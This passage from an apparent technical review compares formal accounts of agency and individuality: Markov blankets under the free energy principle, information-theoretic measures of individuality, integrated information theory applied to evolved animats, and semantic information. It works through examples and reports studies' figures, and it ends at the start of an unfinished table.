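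They also disproved Friston's central lemma from 2013, taken at face value, with a counterexample that satisfies both conditions. Friston had argued that the divergence between the belief and the true distribution must have a gradient of 0, and that the two must therefore be equal. But a gradient of 0 means only that the divergence is constant, so the belief could be equally wrong everywhere. Without that equality, the interpretation in terms of Bayesian inference is unsupported.

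Some later versions exclude certain circulating flows between the four groups of states. Biehl and colleagues prove that, if internal and external states also have no direct influence on each other, the groups form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states can no longer act directly on internal states, and active states can no longer act directly on external states, so the names "sensory" and "active" no longer describe what these states do.

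The 2020 paper by Friston and his colleagues attaches the belief to the expected internal state for each blanket state, rather than to the internal state at that moment, as in 2013. This avoids the counterexample but changes the claim. In the three-variable case, the expected internal state matches the outside perfectly, while the actual one is usually far off. Biehl and colleagues did not conclude that the general idea is hopeless, and they exempt models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

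### How many systems qualify

Aguilera and colleagues examined the simplest systems that could satisfy the principle, with linear rules and weak influences between variables. They found that an ordinary loop of sensing and acting rarely has an exact Markov blanket. It has one only when certain influences happen to cancel or the loop has a special shape, such as a circle in which each group of variables affects only the next.

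The failure can be small when influences are weak. If every influence in their formula has a strength of 0.1 and the noise has unit strength, the entry of the inverse covariance matrix that should be 0 is about −0.005, compared with −0.1 for two variables that directly affect each other. Aguilera and colleagues accept the blanket as an approximation in such cases. But an agent so weakly connected to its environment can do little to change it, and stronger influences generally make the approximation worse.

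The derivation also requires the circulating flows between groups of states to be zero. In these systems, that happens only if the groups influence each other symmetrically. This conflicts with the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require between an agent and its environment.

Aguilera and colleagues' most serious objection is that the principle describes the average change of a system over all the occasions on which its blanket is in a given state, while what the system does on one occasion depends on its history. They calculate that in the symmetric case the average change of the external state is 0, to a first approximation, even though the most likely external state keeps moving. Friston and his colleagues had by then restricted the claim to averages. Aguilera and colleagues reply that, similarly, knowing that a population maximises its fitness on average reveals little about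 what one organism will do next.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, grant that earlier papers were ambiguous about which change they described, but dispute how Aguilera and colleagues treat surprise and free energy. *On Bayesian mechanics* gives a broader reply. It reports that, for a very general class of systems, the probability of finding an approximate blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables grows, and concludes that essentially all physical systems have blankets. If so, the principle applies to organisms after all, but having a blanket does not distinguish them from other physical systems.

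The derivation also assumes a steady state, in which the probabilities never change, whereas organisms grow, age and die. *A Mathematical Walkthrough* requires only that the steady state last for an appreciable time, which might cover much of an adult's life. But the derivation also needs the steady state to define the system's belief, which it takes from the actual statistics of system and environment. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, do not need a steady state because they allow the model they ascribe to a system to differ from its true environment.

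### Blankets that move

The versions published since 2022 differ in what they assume. According to *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026), a 2023 restatement by Friston and colleagues lists three separate conditions: the whole must have a steady state, the blanket condition must hold in that state, and a smooth map must connect the average internal and external states. This restatement therefore no longer treats the map as a consequence of the blanket. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still assumes a steady state in which the blanket condition holds.

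Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, apply the blanket condition to whole histories, or paths, instead of momentary states. For example, given the complete temperature record of a wall between a room and a garden, the temperatures on either side are independent, provided that nothing else connects them. The wall's current temperature is not enough, because both sides may still reflect heat that passed through it yesterday. Independence given the path follows from the absence of direct influence, so this version needs neither a steady state nor a coincidental cancellation. Beck and Ramstead agree that systems with this structure do not generally have a blanket in their steady state.

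Beck and Ramstead also let the boundary move. Friston had denied in 2013 that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket, because gas carries its molecules away almost at once. They blame such conclusions on tying a blanket to fixed components. Their algorithm labels each small element as internal, boundary or environment, lets the labels change over time, and looks for the division that gives the simplest overall dynamics. It correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell, Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls) and a burning fuse. On the fuse, the same piece of cord can belong to the environment at one moment and to the flame's boundary at the next.

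Such a method might find the boundary of an organism that constantly replaces its matter, but it finds the boundary of a flame just as easily. Beck and Ramstead concede that a blanket indicates only a possible division into two interacting subsystems. They also count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike, whatever happens inside, so an agent would be the same type as a non-agent whose boundary behaved the same way.

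Pearson tested the momentary version on a simulated chemical mixture in which spots of one substance grow, divide, compete for another substance and die. The concentration inside a spot and the concentration in a ring just outside it shared 0.075 nats of information (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A perfect blanket would have lowered this to 0, but taking the flow of both substances across the boundary as the blanket raised it to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference between inside and outside, so anyone who knows the flow can work out something about one side from the other, just as anyone who sees the lamp that lights when two coins differ can work out one coin from the other. Taking the concentrations at the boundary as the blanket lowered the shared information slightly, to 0.061 nats.

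A thicker blanket worked when Pearson used a band of the surrounding mixture, along with the flow, and measured the dependence between the inside and a ring beyond the band. The same test gave a similar result on disks of equal size that contained no spot. The negative values are noise in the estimate.

| Dependence in nats | No band, flow alone | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
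| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty disks | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

A band about as wide as a spot's radius separates the inside from the outside, but an even thinner band does so where there is no spot. This kind of blanket therefore comes from diffusion, not from anything special about the spots. Pearson also calculated a free energy for each spot. It rose before division and fell afterwards, as the hypothesis behind the work predicted. But it closely tracked a simple measure of how far a spot's shape differed from the average, and nothing in the equations refers to a belief. The test covers one chemical system without noise, observed at single moments, so it is not evidence against blankets defined over paths.

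Other recent work gives the blanket a smaller role. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), processes such as self-organisation and active self-maintenance create an organism's boundary, and the Markov blanket describes that boundary statistically. *A Matter of Time* (2026) rejects the claim that any system with a blanket is alive or an agent, and uses blankets only after identifying a living system by how it maintains itself. The boundary then comes from self-maintenance, as it did for Barandiaran and colleagues in 2009.

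## Individuality as a system's power to predict its own future

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) start from persistence, whereas the free energy principle starts from a boundary. They define individuals as groupings that carry information from their past into their future. They imagine visitors to an exoplanet who want to find the individuals there but don't know what form life takes, and so can't rely on membranes or genes. The visitors can still measure many variables over time, group some of them together, and check how well the group's present state predicts its next one. The better the prediction, the more individuality the group has. The observer makes these predictions, and the group itself need not predict anything. Baltieri counts the theory as prediction-based, although it ascribes no goals or beliefs to a system.

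### Two ways of dividing the information

The observer divides the variables into a system S and an environment E. If S′ is the system's next state, then S and E together carry I(S′; S, E) bits about it. One can divide this total in two ways:

I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)
I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)

An observer can count all the information S provides about S′ and then add what E provides beyond that, or start with E and add what S provides beyond it. Each order gives two terms, and Krakauer and colleagues associate three of the four with kinds of individual.

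| Term | Symbol | Kind of individual | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(S′; S) | A* | Organismal | An organism that carries much of the information it needs, including information about its surroundings |
| I(S′; S \| E) | A | Colonial | Microbes that adapt through constant interaction with their surroundings |
| I(S′; E \| S) | nC | Environmentally determined | A vortex that temperature differences produce in a fluid |

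A* and A both measure a kind of autonomy. In an earlier proposal, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues explain why one might want both. If the system cannot influence its environment, it makes sense to subtract what the environment already reveals, which gives A. But if the system fully controls its environment, the environment's state results from the system's own actions, so subtracting it would hide the system's autonomy. They recommend ignoring the environment in that case, which gives A*.

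### Three one-bit systems

Suppose S and E are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table compares three rules for S′, with all values in bits.

| Rule | A* = I(S′; S) | nC = I(S′; E \| S) | I(S′; E) | A = I(S′; S \| E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S′ copies S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S′ copies E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S′ is 1 if S and E differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A* and A agree when S′ copies S or E. They differ under the remaining rule, exclusive-or, which is also the rule for the lamp that lights when two coins land differently. S alone gives no information about S′, so A* is 0, meaning that the system does not determine itself at all by this measure. S and E together determine S′, so A is 1 bit, which counts as complete self-determination.

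The disagreement arises because "determines itself" can mean either that the system's present state is enough to predict its next one, or that the present state makes a difference once the environment is fixed. The first is false here. The second is true, since changing S with E fixed always changes S′, but changing E with S fixed always changes S′ too. The bit of information comes from S and E together, and each way of dividing the total assigns it to whichever variable the observer counts last.

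A* and A can also disagree in the opposite direction. If S and E always have the same value and S′ has that value too, A* is 1 and A is 0, because anyone who knows E learns nothing more from S. To separate such cases, Krakauer and colleagues divide the total into four parts: information that only S carries, information that only E carries, information that both carry (shared), and information that appears only when one knows both (synergistic). Then

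A* = unique to S + shared
A = unique to S + synergistic
nC = unique to E + synergistic

The difference A* − A is the shared information minus the synergistic information. It is −1 for the exclusive-or, 0 when S′ copies an independent S, and 1 when S and E are always equal. Researchers disagree about how to calculate the four parts in general, but A*, A and nC require only ordinary mutual information.

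A* also depends on how much the environment varies. If E is 1 only a tenth of the time, the exclusive-or usually leaves S unchanged, and A* rises from 0 to 0.53 bits while A stays at 1. The system therefore looks more like an organism, even though its rule is the same.

### Adaptation or a common cause

Shared information is the hardest part to interpret. Suppose a weathervane has two positions and always moves to where the wind was pointing one step earlier, so that S′ copies E. If the wind keeps its direction from one step to the next with probability 0.9, the vane's present position predicts its next one well, and A* is 0.53 bits. But A is 0, because the vane's present position has no effect on its next one.

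Krakauer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of two interacting units. When the environment had a memory and the system closely followed it, A* was high and both A and nC were low. They describe such a system as having adapted to its environment and internalised information from it. This reasonably describes an animal whose body carries information about the seasons, but the vane also has a high A*.

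Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, argues that an individual's earlier states must cause its later ones, whereas A* can be positive merely because the environment causes both. Bourrat also rejects nC as a measure of individuality because it concerns the environment's effect on the system. A low nC is not evidence of individuality either, since a system that changes at random, independently of its environment, has an nC of 0 even though its earlier states don't affect its later ones.

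Bourrat instead measures the information that S′ carries about S when an experimenter sets S by intervention. Bourrat says this equals A in the model of Krakauer and colleagues. That is true of the vane, where both are 0, but the exclusive-or is a counterexample. If the experimenter sets S while E keeps varying at random, S′ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the intervention yields 0 bits although A is 1. The two agree in this case only if the experimenter also takes account of E in each trial. Bourrat's measure can also be larger than A. If S′ copies S, and E happens always to equal S, the intervention yields 1 bit although A is 0.

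Bourrat accepts that the equality fails in more complicated models, where a system can affect itself through its environment within a single time step. For example, a beaver's dam helps keep the beaver alive, so conditioning on the state of the dam would remove part of the beaver's effect on its own future.

### What counts as an individual

Krakauer and colleagues want the theory to cover cells, organisms, ant colonies, microbial mats, and cultural and technological systems. They regard a membrane as one way for a system to stay together, and other systems may use different ones. A colony's ants can be spread over separate places, and a virus has a lasting identity even though it needs a host cell's machinery to reproduce. An individual need not replicate either, since most worker ants in many species never reproduce. In their theory, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain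 other individuals.

Inert objects can also count as individuals under these measures. A coin that lies undisturbed on a table keeps the same face up. If the observer does not know which face that is, the coin behaves like the system that copies itself, and both A* and A are 1 bit, the maximum for anything with two states. If the observer already knows that it shows heads, both are 0, because no uncertainty remains. An inert object's individuality would therefore depend on which states the observer thinks it might be in. Krakauer and colleagues say that living individuals differ from merely physical things because they also tend to have mechanisms that correct deviations, but none of their formulas measures error correction.

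Another limitation Baltieri lists is that the theory leaves out action. The model includes a rule for how the system affects the environment, but A*, A and nC concern only the system's next state. A system that copies itself scores 1 bit whether it transforms its surroundings or leaves them untouched. The theory therefore does not capture the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require, and it has no norm by which a system could succeed or fail. These measures cannot show that a persistent system is an agent, though persistence may be necessary for agency.

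### Finding the system

An observer must divide the world into a system S and an environment E before calculating anything. Bourrat points out that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 divisions, which is more than a million for 20 variables. In the 2014 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues aimed to find the boundaries with an algorithm. The 2020 paper leaves the algorithm for later and offers the measures as different "windows" on individuality.

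Choosing the division with the highest score doesn't work. Krakauer and colleagues prove that A* and A never fall when the observer moves a variable from the environment into the system, so the largest system always scores at least as high as any of its parts. For example, even if nothing connects two coins on separate tables, they have an A* of 1 bit each and 2 bits together.

Krakauer and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for size, but they do not specify one. A fixed penalty per variable would not identify the coins as separate individuals. With a penalty of 0.5 bits per coin, the pair still scores 1 bit and each coin only 0.5. With any penalty above 1 bit, every score is negative. Bourrat divides the score by the system's entropy, the number of bits needed to specify its state. This removes the advantage of size, but the pair and the single coin then both score 1. Bourrat concedes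 that even the causal measure does not distinguish a whole organism from half of one, and tentatively suggests choosing the coarsest description at which the measure is highest.

Bourrat adds a stability test for groups that may be turning into individuals, as groups of single cells did when they became multicellular organisms. The group's score should be at least as high as its members' scores were before the transition, and it should vary little when the environment changes. This would exclude cells that stay together only because something outside confines them.

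Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, corrected for group size by dividing A* by the number of species in the group. If the species were independent of each other, the result would be the average of their separate scores. The team simulated 10,000 ecosystems for each mutation rate, in which a species' chance of reproducing depended on which other species were present.

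| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest score per species |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5–6 species |
| 0.04 | 3 species |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 species |

Beyond a rate of about 0.05, no stable populations formed and individuality disappeared. When Rajpal and colleagues made all species interact equally, they found no organisation above pairs, which suggests that the larger groups depend on which species affect which. They conclude that natural selection can act on groups of species, but the scores are weaker evidence for this than for joint predictability. The high-scoring groups of six included predators and prey, whose numbers can depend closely on each other even if selection doesn't favour the group as a unit.

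### Time steps and changing parts

The observer also has to choose how far ahead the next state lies. For a switch that changes position with probability 0.1 each second, A* is 0.53 bits over one second and about 0.008 bits over ten. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is critical and hope that the search for individuals will reveal the right time scale along with the right variables. Baltieri adds that the theory applies only to discrete time.

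The difference between the two measures may be less sensitive to how the data are averaged than either measure alone. In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) tracked 105 cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, in seven groups that each grew from one founder to as many as eight cells. They calculated A* − A using a cell's swimming energy as S and the average energy of the other cells in its chamber as E. When they averaged the recordings over longer intervals, both A* and A changed, but the difference stayed close to 0 in the middle of the cells' lives.

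They called a cell "coupled" if its energy was related to the other cells' energy and A* − A was clearly positive. If the energies were related but A* − A was near 0, they called the cell "information-closed" and took this as a sign of autonomy within a group.

| Phase of a cell's life | Coupled | Information-closed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
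| Late | 75% | 13% | 10% |

Ikegami and colleagues conclude that individuality emerges from the community. However, the cells divide at about the same time and swim slowly just before and after dividing, so this shared timing could produce much of the early and late coupling. The coupling is also weak. Among 98 cells in the middle phase, a cell's own state provided on average 0.940 bits of information about its next state, while the state of the others provided 0.050 bits. A* − A cannot exceed the information from the others, so the classification depends on a difference at most about a twentieth as large as the information from a cell's own state.

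The information-closed cells differed more from their parents in how they swam than coupled cells did, with an average divergence of 0.276 compared with 0.173 (p = 0.041 after correction). But the test across all three classes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and seven groups of one species are limited evidence for a general theory.

Another difficulty is that S consists of the same variables at every step, but organisms replace their matter, divide and sometimes merge. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, argues that the theory cannot follow an individual through such changes, or a pattern that moves through its medium. The theory also needs probabilities over many possible histories, so it cannot be applied to a single history. Doubrovinski's alternative follows regions whose contents change by only a few bits per step and which carry the effects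 of interventions forward. A ship whose planks are replaced one at a time can then remain the same individual. If someone builds another ship from the old planks, the original has divided into two, and there is no further fact about which is the original.

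## Integrated information: agents as causes that cannot be divided into parts

The measures of Krakauer and colleagues give two unconnected coins a higher score as a pair than either coin gets alone. Integrated information theory (IIT) avoids this result by measuring what a set of things would lose if someone cut it into parts. A cut between the coins changes nothing, so they do not form one system. Baltieri places IIT in the causality-based family because it requires the parts to affect one another; being able to predict one part from another is not enough.

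### From consciousness to agency

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory (IIT) to explain consciousness. An experience is a single whole, and Tononi looked for physical systems that are wholes in a comparable sense. His 2004 paper, *An information integration theory of consciousness*, gives a digital camera's sensor as a counterexample. The sensor consists of many photodiodes, but changing the state of some doesn't affect the others, so they remain separate however detailed the picture is.

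*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers usually take the boundary between an agent and its environment for granted. A method for finding where a causally unified system ends could supply that boundary, whether or not the system is conscious. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) gives Larissa Albantakis's 2018 definition of an agent as an open physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and can perform actions that causally originate within it.

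IIT provides a way to calculate an agent's borders, and a related method, actual causation, traces where the agent's actions originate. These address two of the three requirements from 2009, individuality and being a source of activity, but the definition contains no norm by which an agent could succeed or fail.

Integration does not imply action either. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) concluded that "will", the sense that an experience offers an opportunity to act, is not essential to experience, because one can conceive of experiences without it. A system could therefore be highly integrated and do nothing, which is why Albantakis's definition needs its second part.

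### How the calculation works

The current version, 4.0, appeared in its final form in 2023. It applies to a network of units that each have a finite number of states and change in discrete steps. To use it, a researcher must know the network's transition probabilities, which are how likely each next state is after an intervention sets the network to any given state.

The researcher picks a candidate set of units and treats everything else as background, so that only the set's influence on itself counts. If the set is in state s, its power over its own next state s′ is

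ii_e = max over s′ of p(s′ | s) · log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

Here p(s′) is the average probability of s′ over all the states the set could have been in, weighted equally. The equal weights avoid a problem with A*, whose value depends on how often the environment takes each of its states. A parallel formula measures how strongly a given previous state accounts for the present one. The theory measures both quantities in "ibits", which are bits weighted by a probability.

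The next step is to cut the set into parts by replacing some of the inputs between them with random noise. The loss on the effect side is

φ_e = p(s′ | s) · log₂ [ p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s) ]

with any negative value set to 0. There is a similar loss φ_c on the cause side, and the smaller of the two counts, because a system must both affect itself and be affected by itself. Of all possible cuts, the relevant one does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could sever. Without this adjustment, the calculation would often separate a single unit from the rest merely because such a cut severs few connections. The loss from the chosen cut is the system's integrated information, φ_s.

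Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φ_s. The exclusion rule keeps only the set with the highest φ_s, called a complex, and the search is then repeated among the remaining units. In a three-unit example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, all three units together have a φ_s of 0.13, while one pair has a φ_s of 0.17. The pair is therefore the complex, and the third unit belongs to its background.

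Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, applied the rule to eight units and found three complexes: a single unit that strongly influenced itself (0.49), a ring of five (0.12) and a noisy pair (0.06). Any four units of the ring had a low score without the fifth, because a cut could then avoid all the strong connections. Unlike A*, φ_s can fall when a set grows, so it can mark where one system ends and another begins.

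### A loop and a chain

Suppose units A and B can each be 0 or 1, and at every step each copies the other's last value. If A is 1 and B is 0, the next state is certain to be A = 0 and B = 1. Averaged over the four possible present states, that next state has probability ¼, so ii_e is log₂ 4 = 2 ibits.

Cutting the connection from B to A makes A's input random, with both values equally likely. The probability of the expected next state falls to ½, a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting both connections lowers it to ¼, a loss of 2 ibits. Both cuts lose 1 ibit per connection, so they tie. In a tie, version 4.0 uses the cut with the larger total loss, which makes φ_s 2 ibits. The cause side gives the same result, since each state has only one possible predecessor. Each unit alone has a φ_s of zero because neither directly affects itself, so the pair is a complex.

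Now suppose B copies A, but A copies a sensor outside the pair. No connection runs from B to A, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and φ_s is 0. φ_s is also 0 for any set of units in which some unit has no path to another. In a ring, every unit has a path to every other, and a ring of six slightly noisy copying units scores 1.74 ibits. Adding more units does not raise the score.

Most people would consider a loop of two copying units too simple to be an agent, but it has the causal border that Albantakis's definition requires. φ_s does not measure whether that border is stable, because it describes a system in one state at one moment. According to Baltieri and colleagues, later work by Albantakis addresses the continuity of agents over time, and Martin Biehl has built a related measure for patterns that extend through space and time. φ_s also does not measure self-maintenance, because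 the calculation takes the network's connections as fixed.

### Animats

Albantakis and her colleagues have studied these ideas in animats, small simulated agents whose networks evolve. Juel and colleagues used animats with at most eight on-off units: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units in between. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a 35-by-16 grid while a block falls diagonally towards it. A sensor is on whenever the block is directly above it. The animat must catch blocks of some widths and avoid others, so it has to work out the block's width and direction.

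For each task, Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations of 100 animats over 30,000 generations. Animats that handled more blocks correctly were more likely to be copied, with mutations, into the next generation.

| Task | Sensors | Widths to catch | Widths to avoid | Runs reaching 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 3 | 49 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 of 50 |
| Hard task | 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 48 of 50 |

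Albantakis and colleagues found in 2014 that animats developed denser connections and higher integrated information when their tasks were hard given their sensors. Juel and colleagues later confirmed the pattern for connections. In their study, networks generally became more complex as fitness rose, and connections among hidden units were densest in successful animats with one sensor. Edlund and colleagues had reported in 2011 that integrated information also increases with fitness.

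A likely reason is that an animat with one sensor needs memory to combine what it senses over several steps. Loops among hidden units can provide that memory, and they also make a positive φ_s possible. Selection rewarded only correct catches and avoidances, so integration may have been a by-product of fitting enough memory into four units. The experiments suggest that integration is a common way of solving such tasks with few units, but they do not establish that an agent needs it.

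### Tracing an action to its causes

To find what caused a particular action, Juel and colleagues looked for the part of the previous state that the action makes most probable. If y is what happened and x is a candidate cause, the strength of the link is

α = log₂ [ p(x | y) / p_cut(x | y) ]

where the cut is again the least damaging one. Consider an AND gate, which is on only when both its inputs were on. If the gate is on, the probability that both inputs were on rises from ¼ to 1, so α is 2 bits. If the gate is off, the probability that a given input was off rises only from ½ to ⅔, and α is 0.415 bits.

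The team applied this analysis to the motors, then to the causes it found, stopping after 15 steps or when only sensors remained. In animats with one sensor, hidden units accounted for a larger share of the causal strength than in the baseline group. Animats with the hard task had longer and more complicated causal chains than the baseline group, but hidden units did not account for a larger share. Juel and colleagues suggest that this share indicates to what extent an action comes from within the agent.

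Part of the difference in shares may come from the number of sensors. With one sensor and four hidden units, an even division would give the hidden units 80% of the causes, compared with 67% with two sensors. In addition, the main analysis of the one-sensor task used only the 11 successful runs.

A harder problem is deciding how far back to trace an action's causes. The state of a hidden unit can result from what a sensor detected several steps earlier, so an action that originates inside the agent when traced back one step may originate outside it when traced back ten. Juel and colleagues leave open whether the causes of an action's causes are themselves causes of the action. Without an answer, the second half of Albantakis's definition measures the degree to which actions originate inside the agent over a chosen period, but doesn't set a threshold for agency.

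### An agent made of 72 gates

People usually attribute actions to animals or people, not to molecules. *A macro agent and its actions* tests whether causal analysis can justify this preference for the larger scale. The animat in the study handled 97.7% of blocks correctly. At the fine level, it consisted of 72 logic gates, which the team grouped into seven larger units: two sensors, three hidden units and two motors. Four steps of the gates made up one step of the larger units.

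The study used version 3.0 of the theory, from *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014). The 43 gates inside the hidden units had an integrated information of only 0.032, because the least damaging cut affected just two gates. The same cut disrupted more of the influences among the three hidden units, so integrated information was higher at that larger scale. The sensors and motors have only one-way connections with the hidden units, so under this theory they fall outside the border and are part of the animat's environment.

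The team then asked why the animat moved left, which it does when one motor is on and the other off. At the level of gates, each motor's state had its own cause, with strengths of 2 and 0.415 bits, but nothing explained why the two states occurred together. At the larger scale, the combination also had a cause, which added 0.35 bits. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the gates suffice to predict the movement, but argue that only the larger scale explains it as one action.

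However, that cause consists of two hidden units and a sensor, and the sensor lies outside the agent's border. The action therefore does not start wholly within the agent as the theory identifies it. The team also built the gates to reproduce a known seven-unit network, so the study shows that a larger scale can score higher, but not how often this happens in nature.

The result may not hold under version 4.0, which counts a group of parts as a larger unit only if the group is more integrated than anything inside it. The gates within each hidden unit form no loops, so each group would score 0 for integration and fail this test.

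### Same behaviour, different verdicts

Two systems can behave identically but have different integrated information (φ_s). *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three devices that could open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Each has three on-off units and cycles through eight overall states. Two of them have a φ_s of 2 ibits. In the third, the first unit influences the other two but neither influences it, so φ_s is 0 and the device divides into three separate systems. An ordinary binary counter works this way. Its first unit flips with every coin, its second flips when the first is on, and its third flips when the first two are both on.

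The defence is that "being is not doing". What a system is depends on how its units affect one another, and a researcher can discover this by intervening on them even if the system's behaviour doesn't reveal it. This may be reasonable for consciousness, but agency depends on what a system does. Under Albantakis's definition, a network built like the third counter would not be a single agent even if it steered an animat perfectly.

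Still, looking inside a system can show where its actions come from, which methods based on behaviour cannot do. Orseau and colleagues calculated a 0.999 probability that a triangle was an agent, although the experimenters had chosen its moves. A causal analysis would trace those moves to the experimenters. One could still ask where actions come from without requiring that their source be integrated, but would then need another way to determine the agent's border.

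### Agents need alternatives

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) change the scores of many of these examples with a revision in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*. They argue that a system cannot make a difference to itself if its present state leaves it only one possible future. They add a measure of the alternatives open to the system, −log₂ p(s′ | s), which is 0 when the next state is certain. The system's score cannot exceed this measure or its counterpart for past states.

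In the loop of two copying units, if each unit independently copies correctly with probability r, the earlier formula gives 2r² log₂(2r) ibits and the new limit is −2 log₂ r.

| Chance that a unit copies correctly | 2023 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 77% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

A perfect loop's score falls from 2 ibits to 0. Anything else that is fully deterministic also scores 0, including a single unit that always keeps its state, which had scored 1. This removes an awkward case, since such a unit behaves like the undisturbed coin that counted as an individual under Krakauer and colleagues' measures. But the animats in both studies described above also had deterministic networks, so they would score 0 at the level of their units.

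Mayner and colleagues reply in general terms that determinism among small parts need not remove alternatives at a larger scale, where one state can cover many arrangements of the parts and outside influences vary. They also connect the revision with agency, which they say requires both alternatives and the ability to select one. Under the formula, however, any uncertainty about the next state counts as an alternative. A copying error makes another outcome possible without giving the loop any control over which one occurs.

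### Large systems and a single scale

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible. The 43 gates of the larger animat's hidden units allow about 8.8 trillion candidate sets, each with many possible cuts. The team had to search each group of gates separately for the weakest cut, and acknowledged that some smaller set or intermediate scale might score higher. The review *Integrated information theory* (2026) stresses that the algorithm is only a way for researchers to calculate or approximate the theory's quantities, so the difficulty of the calculation does not refute the theory. But to use φ_s to decide whether a bacterium is an agent, researchers would have to measure the bacterium's transition probabilities and find a reliable approximation.

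Baltieri cites a 2018 paper by Miguel Aguilera and Ezequiel Di Paolo, *Integrated information and autonomy in the thermodynamic limit*, which avoids exact calculation by studying idealised networks of infinite size. Aguilera and Di Paolo used a modified measure and found that a growing system stays integrated only near a critical point, where small disturbances have large effects. In their models, the measure could also separate an agent from its environment. Because they changed the measure, their result supports the general idea of integration more than the formulas of version 4.0.

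Baltieri's main reservation about IIT is that it allows agency at only one scale. The exclusion rule can select that scale by a narrow margin. In one six-unit network from the 2023 paper, the whole scores 0.15 and four of its units score 0.27, so only the four form a complex, even though all six behave as an integrated whole. *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, published in 2025, explains that under IIT, the excluded systems exist at best from the perspective of some other conscious being and do not "truly exist". If the highest-scoring system in a person is a region of the brain, the person's body is not part of the agent.

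The rule also makes a system's status depend on its surroundings. If someone strengthened the connections to the other two units until the whole network scored above 0.27, the four-unit complex would no longer count as a system, even if its own score stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of defining agency by what a system is in itself.

Defenders reply that a system must have definite borders, and that the most integrated set of units should determine them. A definition of agency could use a weaker condition, requiring only that a set score highly compared with similar sets. Marshall and colleagues allow that such sets may be biologically interesting even when they are not complexes, and the study of the 72-gate animat looked only for a local causal border. The weaker condition would allow agents within agents, but the definition would then need another reason to exclude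 a loop of two noisy copying units.

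## Semantic information: correlations a system needs in order to persist

A system can be highly integrated without benefiting from the integration. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, look for systems that could not persist without information about their surroundings. They use "syntactic information" for all correlations between a system and its environment, and "semantic information" for the part that helps the system persist. For example, a bird that hides food is correlated with its forest in many ways, because the local sun fades its feathers and mud sticks to its feet. Of these correlations, it needs only the ones that record where the food is to survive the winter.

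### Measuring what a system needs

The researcher first divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, chooses a period τ over which to follow them, and specifies how likely each combination of their states is at the start, p(x₀, y₀). The researcher also needs a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's later states:

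V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

There are far more ways to be dead than alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms outnumber the living ones by about 2^46,000,000 to 1. A system whose later states have high entropy is therefore unlikely to be alive. If 2^10 of a system's 2^100 states are living and its entropy is 55 bits, their approximate formula puts its chance of being alive at no more than (100 − 55)/(100 − 10), or ½.

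The next step is to scramble the correlations. A full scrambling replaces p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀)p(y₀), which amounts to dealing out the same birds at random among the same forests. System and environment then follow their usual rules until time τ. The value of information is the viability that this costs:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

A partial scrambling uses a function φ that lumps some states of the environment together, so that the system no longer carries information about the differences between them. Stored semantic information is the least mutual information that still leaves viability unchanged, and semantic efficiency is its share of the total:

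S_stored = min over φ of I_φ(X₀; Y₀), provided that V_φ = V
efficiency = S_stored / I(X₀; Y₀)

### A bird with four sites

Suppose a bird has hidden food at one of four sites, each equally likely, and remembers which. It has time for one trip. Sites 1 and 2 are so close together that a bird at either will find food hidden at the other. A bird that eats always ends in the same state, and one that starves decays into one of 1,024 equally likely states, which is 10 bits of entropy.

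| Bird's memory | Bits shared with the forest | Chance of eating | Later entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
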